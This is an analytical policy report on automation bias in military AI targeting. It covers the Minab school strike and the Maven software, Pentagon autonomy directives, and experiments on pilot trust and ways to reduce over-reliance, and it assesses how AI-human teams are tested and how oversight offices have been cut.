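Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Under US doctrine, a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Maven software now comes between the original intelligence and the later reviews, so the lawyers and commanders may see a case it has already assembled. If Maven also drafted the legal justification, the lawyer would start with an argument for the strike instead of the evidence.

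### What is known about the Minab school

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The most detailed account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

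The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The military's main database still listed the site as a Guard facility, although walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

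Reviewers may also have had old images. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The reported age may be approximate, or the changes may have been visible in the reviewers' images but hard to recognise.

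In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the strike on people, because people had gathered the intelligence and maintained the list. Albergotti added that software could have prevented it by comparing new and old images, or simply searching the internet. In September, the officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It was not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame.

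These accounts are compatible. People could have left a false record in the database, and others could have failed to check it because they thought the software would raise an alarm. That would be an omission error, like those of the students who missed events their aid did not flag, and it could have happened without Maven misreading anything.

However, the public evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike. The military already listed the site as a Guard facility, so planners might have chosen it without Maven. No public account shows whether a learned model or an ordinary database function put it among the first day's targets, or whether the staff who expected too much of Maven handled this site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in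 AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since the process is supposed to work that way, but his statement does not show what that person saw or checked.

Maven's ability to recognise objects probably mattered little here. Military Times cites Defense Department data that it identifies them correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but if planners took the location from a list, as the accounts suggest, nobody needed software to recognise the building. Even a perfect image recogniser could have helped only if someone had used it to check a recent picture for signs of a school.

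The case is better evidence about the conditions for review. Reviewers were short of time. Independent information existed, but in a system that did not feed the targeting database. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had the relevant expertise, from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Lack of authority was probably not the problem, since Albergotti's sources said that a site identified as a school would have come off the list. The civilian-harm team's work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, but it is uncertain whether its review would have identified the site as a school.

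The inquiry's report could settle several of these questions. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it.

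### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (last reissued in January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

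The directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and to test them under realistic conditions, including against an opponent's countermeasures. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and before they enter service. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft is normally exempt from this review, but only if the aircraft will not choose new targets after it loses contact with its operator. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it doesn't specify how much time or information a person needs to exercise appropriate judgment.

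In April 2026, the Joint Staff approved a new version of its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that the doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

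In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Tan argued in July that the definitions need updating because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

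### Does the directive leave out decision support?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive has a serious gap because it covers weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks plans. Policymakers have paid less attention to this software because a person still makes the final decision. But the software shapes that decision by selecting which options the person sees, and the person may not have time to verify its output.

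Their argument fits Maven well, because Maven is not a weapon. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates an officer approved meets the directive's requirements for operator selection, regardless of how the coordinates got on the list. A developer could therefore satisfy every requirement for the missile without anyone testing how often the targeting software's users approve bad recommendations.

It fits an uncrewed combat jet less well. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, as long as the operator selects the targets. Recognition software built into an armed jet would therefore fall under the directive, even though a person decides whether to fire. It is much less clear whether the directive covers a separate program that runs on an air battle manager's screen and sends targets to that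 jet. Two programs could give a pilot the same wrong label but fall under different rules because only one is part of the weapon system.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They would name one person as accountable for each engagement, require legal reviews and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and keep records that investigators can read. Such records would have helped resolve the questions about Minab. Repeated review might not have helped much, because reviewers at every stage could have consulted the same outdated entry.

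### Targeting law and command responsibility

The contrary view is that the existing rules already apply to people who use decision support. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether the target came from a paper map or a learned model. United Nations investigators applied that rule to Minab and found, without needing a rule about AI, that the United States had failed in this obligation and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

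Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends the American approach on similar grounds. She argues that requiring "appropriate" human judgement suits many kinds of system, and that commanders and operators remain responsible when an autonomous system causes an accident, as they do when a ship runs aground. In her view, a blanket requirement for a "human-in-the-loop" gives a false sense of security and can add to the load on people already under stress. She cites F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's attitude more reliably.

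The catapult example supports Kahn's point about control, but it resembles Auto GCAS more than target selection. A launch follows almost the same course every time, and engineers can check the result at once. Kahn herself argues that the danger lies in how people use these systems, and recommends testing, doctrine and training. Her disagreement with Rosen and Anderson-Samways is therefore less about the danger than about whether it needs a new written rule. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute such failures mainly to human error, unless procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking.

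Command responsibility gives officers a reason to check, but it usually takes effect after people have died. It also depends on an investigation that can reconstruct what the officer knew. The Navy relieved the captain of the Gettysburg after investigators examined his decision, while the Minab inquiry remains unpublished. Targeting law does not specify what error rate a developer must measure before an air force buys the software, or how testers should measure whether users notice its mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are therefore persuasive about testing before use, but less so if readers take their argument to mean that nobody is responsible now.

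By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. Under this non-binding declaration, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that suit the context, and be less prone to automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it includes the decision support that the Pentagon's weapons directive may leave out.

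A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The provisional version of May 2025, as Kahn and colleagues report, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes beyond training, since a state cannot detect automation bias without observing how its operators respond to wrong advice. But the text concerns autonomous weapons, so a planning tool like Maven might again fall outside it. Neither document limits how many wrong recommendations reviewers may approve, and a state could follow the declaration's wording on training without measuring how many they do approve.

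## What reduces over-reliance in practice?

A remedy for over-reliance works if operators approve fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more correct ones. Air forces can redesign the display, train the operator, measure trust in flight, or test the person and the software together. Studies of pilots mostly report trust, workload or overall accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence of how many errors each remedy would prevent.

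### Asking for the person's answer first

Software can hold back its label until the operator has entered one. The operator then has to look at the evidence, and disagreements between the two labels show which tracks to check again.

Suppose every track is either friendly or hostile, the operator labels 80 of 100 tracks correctly, the software labels 90 correctly, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 26 tracks and agree on a wrong label for only 2, whereas an operator who accepted every software label would pass on 10 errors. But someone has to settle the 26 disagreements, and labeling all 100 tracks by hand takes the operator more than eight minutes at five seconds each. That is practical for planners drawing up a target list days ahead, but too slow for a crew under missile attack.

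The evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance is suggestive at best. The West Point cadets, who answered first, followed wrong advice much less often than the people in Baker and colleagues' drone experiment, who saw the AI's answer from the start. But neither team varied the order, and the drone task allowed much less time, so the order may explain little of the difference.

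### Showing uncertainty

A display can also show how confident the software is. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes two experiments that support doing so. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that people matched their trust to a system better when they saw its current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested four kinds of cue about the quality of the automation, and people who saw any of them did better than people who saw none. Okamura and Yamada recommend showing a cue only when a person's trust is clearly wrong, which takes less of the person's attention but requires software that can detect misplaced trust.

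A confidence score helps only if it is accurate. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet that controlled four uncrewed jets. Each mission had five tracks, a mix of air defence targets and decoys. The tablet gave each track a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and under the rules of engagement a score above 80 counted as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some of the scores inaccurate.

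Participants could open each jet's sensor readings to check the combined score, but they still identified tracks significantly less accurately in missions where most scores were bad than in missions where most were good. Nobody flew without scores, so the experiment does not show whether a bad score is worse than no score.

### When explanations backfire

An explanation is meant to help the operator judge whether the software had good grounds for its answer, but it can make this harder. The software that produced a wrong label also produces the reason for it, and a plausible reason makes the label look as if someone had checked it. Parakh and Feigh cite studies in which people trusted explanations too much, misused visualisations or held their existing beliefs more firmly. CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

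Explanations also take time to read. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, compared transparent displays, which show more of what the automation is doing, with opaque ones. With the transparent displays, people had a higher workload, monitored the system less well and understood the situation less well. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust, so the transparent displays in this experiment did harm by taking up attention rather than by making people trust the automation too much.

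The same experiment suggests an easier improvement, which is to let people choose when to hand a task to the automation. Those who did so kept a better understanding of the situation, and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated. A fighter pilot could make that choice more easily before a fight than during one.

### Letting the software decline to answer

Software that abstains gives no label when its confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose that without abstaining it labels 1,000 tracks and gets 50 wrong, and the 100 tracks with the lowest confidence include 30 of those errors. If it abstains on these 100, only 20 of its remaining 900 labels are wrong. The operator must identify the other 100 unaided, and total errors fall only if the operator gets more than 70 of them right.

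Abstention also fails when the software gives a wrong answer a high confidence score, as it may with an unfamiliar radar. If confidence scores fall in unfamiliar conditions, the software will hand over the most tracks when the operator is busiest. Scielzo and Lin's tablet gave every track a score, so their experiment cannot show how pilots would react to a track without one.

### Training with failures

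Instructors can plant wrong labels in a simulator so that operators learn what the software's errors look like. Two findings suggest doing this early. Parakh and Feigh cite an experiment in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion later relied on the AI more and showed stronger automation bias than people who first saw a wrong one. Scielzo and Lin found that participants based their trust on the first few recommendations in a mission, and that this trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed later.

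Scielzo and Lin's result needs checking, because their text and table differ on which mission began with good recommendations. They also found that trust seemed to reset with each mission, so a single lesson about failures may not last. Their participants learned each track's true identity soon after attacking or dismissing it, but combat pilots often do not.

Planting too many errors may teach operators to reject good advice, for example if one label in five is wrong in training but only one in a hundred is wrong in service. Instructors could vary the error rate between sessions and tell operators afterwards what it was, so that they practise noticing when it changes instead of learning one fixed level of suspicion.

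Practising without the software preserves the skills that operators need to check it. It also lets instructors measure how accurate each person is unaided, which they need to know to judge whether that person should have overruled the software. This practice takes simulator and flying time. The Air France 447 crash is a warning against leaving it out, but does not show how many hours are enough.

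### Teaching what the software cannot do

Trust learned on one system can carry over to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car then trusted other cars just as much, including potentially less capable ones. Pilots who move between suppliers' software, or between versions of one program, could make the same mistake. Tesla's 2023 update came with a written summary that drivers could skip, and no training or certification. An air force that retrains a model between flights would have little time to give pilots more than that.

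CSET recommends that operators of decision support systems used in lethal operations pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that an officer in each unit record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes. The proposals are sensible, but CSET cites no trial in which they reduced errors.

Operators also need to know when a fault in one aircraft is likely to be present in others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots watched four simulated uncrewed jets for errors and chose one for a strike. An unreliable jet did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Continuing to trust the other jets is reasonable if one has a damaged sensor, but a mistake if all four run the same faulty software.

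### Measuring trust during a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which produced the X-62A dogfights, also tried to measure pilots' trust from their behaviour. In the method Javorsek (2022) outlines in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, the pilot acts as mission commander while software handles much of the dogfight, and a helmet-mounted eye tracker records how the pilot divides attention between the mission and the dogfight. The software company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with support from the University of Iowa, Collins Aerospace and Raytheon, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*.

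*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports results from real flights in which nine pilots managed a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in nine dogfight scenarios. The researchers, from Iowa and Collins, recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with conventional trust questionnaires and concluded that all three could indicate trust in real time. They had not yet worked out how to tell appropriate trust from too much or too little.

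That last step is the hard one. Taylor, who worked on the problem at SoarTech, borrows a definition from Okamura and Yamada that shows why. Let P_auto be the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, P_person the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P_trust the pilot's own estimate of P_auto. Then

over-trust: P_auto < P_person < P_trust

under-trust: P_trust < P_person < P_auto.

If a pilot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and believes that the agent would succeed 90 per cent of the time, the pilot trusts the agent too much if its true rate is 70 per cent. If its true rate is 85 per cent, the same belief leads to the right choice. An eye tracker can at best help to estimate the pilot's belief, P_trust. The pilot's and agent's actual success rates have to come from tests under similar conditions, and an air force lacks such tests when it meets a new opponent.

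SoarTech's virtual-reality cockpit showed pilots whether the agent classified its position as offensive or defensive, along with a separate program's estimate of the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the offensive-or-defensive indicator useful. The estimate was difficult to compute and would help them only if it was reliable. The designers also had to slow the display down because the agent reassessed the fight several times a second.

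Asking pilots how much they trust a system is easier but less informative. In another study, USAARL found that such answers were not enough to predict whether aviators would use automation. Aviators also complied more when their workload was higher, so a busy pilot may follow software he says he distrusts. Sensors can also fail, as when the metal shell of Scielzo and Lin's simulator interfered with their wireless wristbands and left heart rate as the only usable body measurement.

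A later experiment, partly funded through ACE, tried to correct pilots' attention as well as measure it. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) flew pilots through live combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomous agents in control. When a system guided their attention, pilots did their other tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. But greater trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. To show that over-reliance fell, the researchers would have to make the agents err at a known rate and count the errors that pilots caught with and without the system.

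### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

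p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. If one of the 300 trials fails, that upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The same arithmetic explains a figure that Javorsek used to show how far air combat lags behind self-driving cars. He said it would take 275 million miles to prove a self-driving vehicle at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The cars would have to cover that distance without a death. Three divided by 275 million gives about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which was roughly the American rate in the mid-2010s.

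The limit applies only to the conditions in the trials. If testers divide 300 trials equally among four kinds of weather, each kind has only 75, which supports a limit of about 4 per cent. An opponent who can choose the weather will choose the kind in which the system performs worst. The trials must also be independent. Ten intercepts on one flight share the same aircraft, crew and weather, so 300 intercepts from 30 flights may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support a limit of about 10 per cent.

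### Testing the pair

A test of the software alone cannot show how often a person will act on its errors, and an ordinary test of the person and software together will include too few errors to measure this. If the software mislabels 2 per cent of tracks, 300 tracks will contain about six wrong labels. An operator who caught all six could still miss as many as 39 per cent of wrong labels in the long run. Testers would need about 15,000 tracks to collect 300 wrong labels naturally, so they have to plant errors. They should scatter these through ordinary sessions, because an operator who expects a trick will check more than usual.

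| Condition | What testers change | What they count, besides model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Keep some aircraft types, radar modes and weather out of the training data | Wrong labels accepted and correct labels rejected, for familiar and unfamiliar cases |
| Active opponent | Let a red team practise against a frozen copy of the software | Friendly aircraft attacked and threats missed after each round of practice |
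| Degraded data link | Delay, drop or falsify reports without warning the operator | Actions based on old or false tracks, and the time before the operator notices |

In each condition, testers should compare the person alone, the software alone, and the two together. The person's review is harmful in that condition if the pair does worse than the software alone, and the software is harmful if the pair does worse than the person alone. Testers should also weight errors by the harm they would do.

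Such tests are expensive. Javorsek pointed out in 2022 that car makers had needed about 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles to move from partial towards full automation, while the Air Force had one test aircraft and very few flight hours. He wanted to turn whole squadrons into test aircraft and record the hours flown between disengagements. That would produce far more data, but a pilot who rarely disengages the software may be supervising a good system or failing to notice a bad one. Testers could tell which only by checking the recordings for errors that the pilot let pass.

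### A manual for surprising aircraft

On 1 September 2026, Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, proposed a manual for people who supervise uncrewed jets. As a test pilot, he had overridden a wrong turn by one such jet. Search (2026) argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that supervisors should expect behaviour that is both surprising and correct, and judge it on its merits. He fears that without such guidance, the Air Force will have paid for autonomy and received "just another drone".

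The manual would cover every aircraft that runs the same kind of software, just as the Air Force's flight-test manual covers many types of aircraft. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, which may differ from how hard it is for a person. For example, moving the corner of a patrol area makes little difference to a pilot, but software trained on rectangular areas may handle the new shape badly. Simulations would show how reliable the software is at each task.

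Search also wants the rating to depend on how much attention the operator can spare. He says one person could manage perhaps hundreds of aircraft on fixed patrols, but only one when landing it with a joystick. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send an instruction only once every five minutes, so the manual would rate the same task as riskier under that pilot's supervision.

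Operators may learn to excuse an agent's errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 20 are faulty, and that 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones surprise the operator. Of the 67 surprising manoeuvres, 18 are faulty and nearly three quarters are correct, so an operator who overrides every surprise rejects 49 correct manoeuvres. If 100 of the 1,000 manoeuvres are faulty in unfamiliar conditions, and the same percentages surprise the operator, 135 manoeuvres are surprising and two thirds of those are faulty. An operator who has learned to assume that surprising manoeuvres are correct will then be wrong about most of them.

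Search anticipates part of this problem. He wants operators to compare the day's conditions with the agent's training, and he warns that a bug in the latest update can cause failures no matter how much good training data the agent had. But his map of reliability would be least accurate where the operator needs it most, because simulations cannot include an opponent's unknown tactics. It would also be out of date after each update until somebody reran the simulations.

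The proposal is better than relying on operators' intuition, as long as the manual also sets limits that apply however surprising the agent's behaviour is. These might include a minimum distance from other aircraft, the edge of the cleared airspace and any step towards firing a weapon. Search already excludes target selection and weapons from what he expects the agent to control. An operator could let a strange manoeuvre continue within the limits, but would override the agent if it crossed one, before trying to work out why it had done so.

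The Air Force could test the manual before adopting it. Testers would show two groups of operators the same recorded manoeuvres, some brilliant and some faulty, and give only one group the manual. If that group accepted more of the brilliant manoeuvres but also more of the faulty ones, the manual would have made operators more willing to accept manoeuvres but no better at telling brilliant ones from faulty ones.

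### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon has cut staff at the independent office that would normally notice if a weapon's tests left out the operator. That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees how the armed services test weapons under realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its reorganisation in May 2025, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026).

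The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The cuts make it less likely that an outsider would catch a poor test, but they are not evidence that the Air Force has tested its uncrewed jets badly, since the services run their own tests.

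Congress and the public also have less information. By May 2026, DOT&E had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That summer it took its annual reports off the public internet because, an official said, opponents could use AI to find American weaknesses in them (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). The concern is plausible, but the decision prevents outside researchers from checking claims about how well a system works.

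Policy has moved towards faster adoption. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a board, created under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The strategy also calls for adopting leading commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. A team would have to complete ten independent trials a day to reach 300 in that time, and those would support a 1 per cent limit in only one set of conditions. The article argues that haste could be self-defeating, because operators bypass a system whose failures nobody has mapped.

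In a separate review of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly during development and continually collecting input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Input from users would help most with over-reliance, if testers record what users do as well as what they say about the system.

The Pentagon office that promotes responsible use of AI is short of people too. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had found risks in operational use, and three did not know whether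 anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Without that monitoring, the Air Force will not find out whether operators have stopped checking the system. The sample was small, though, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.
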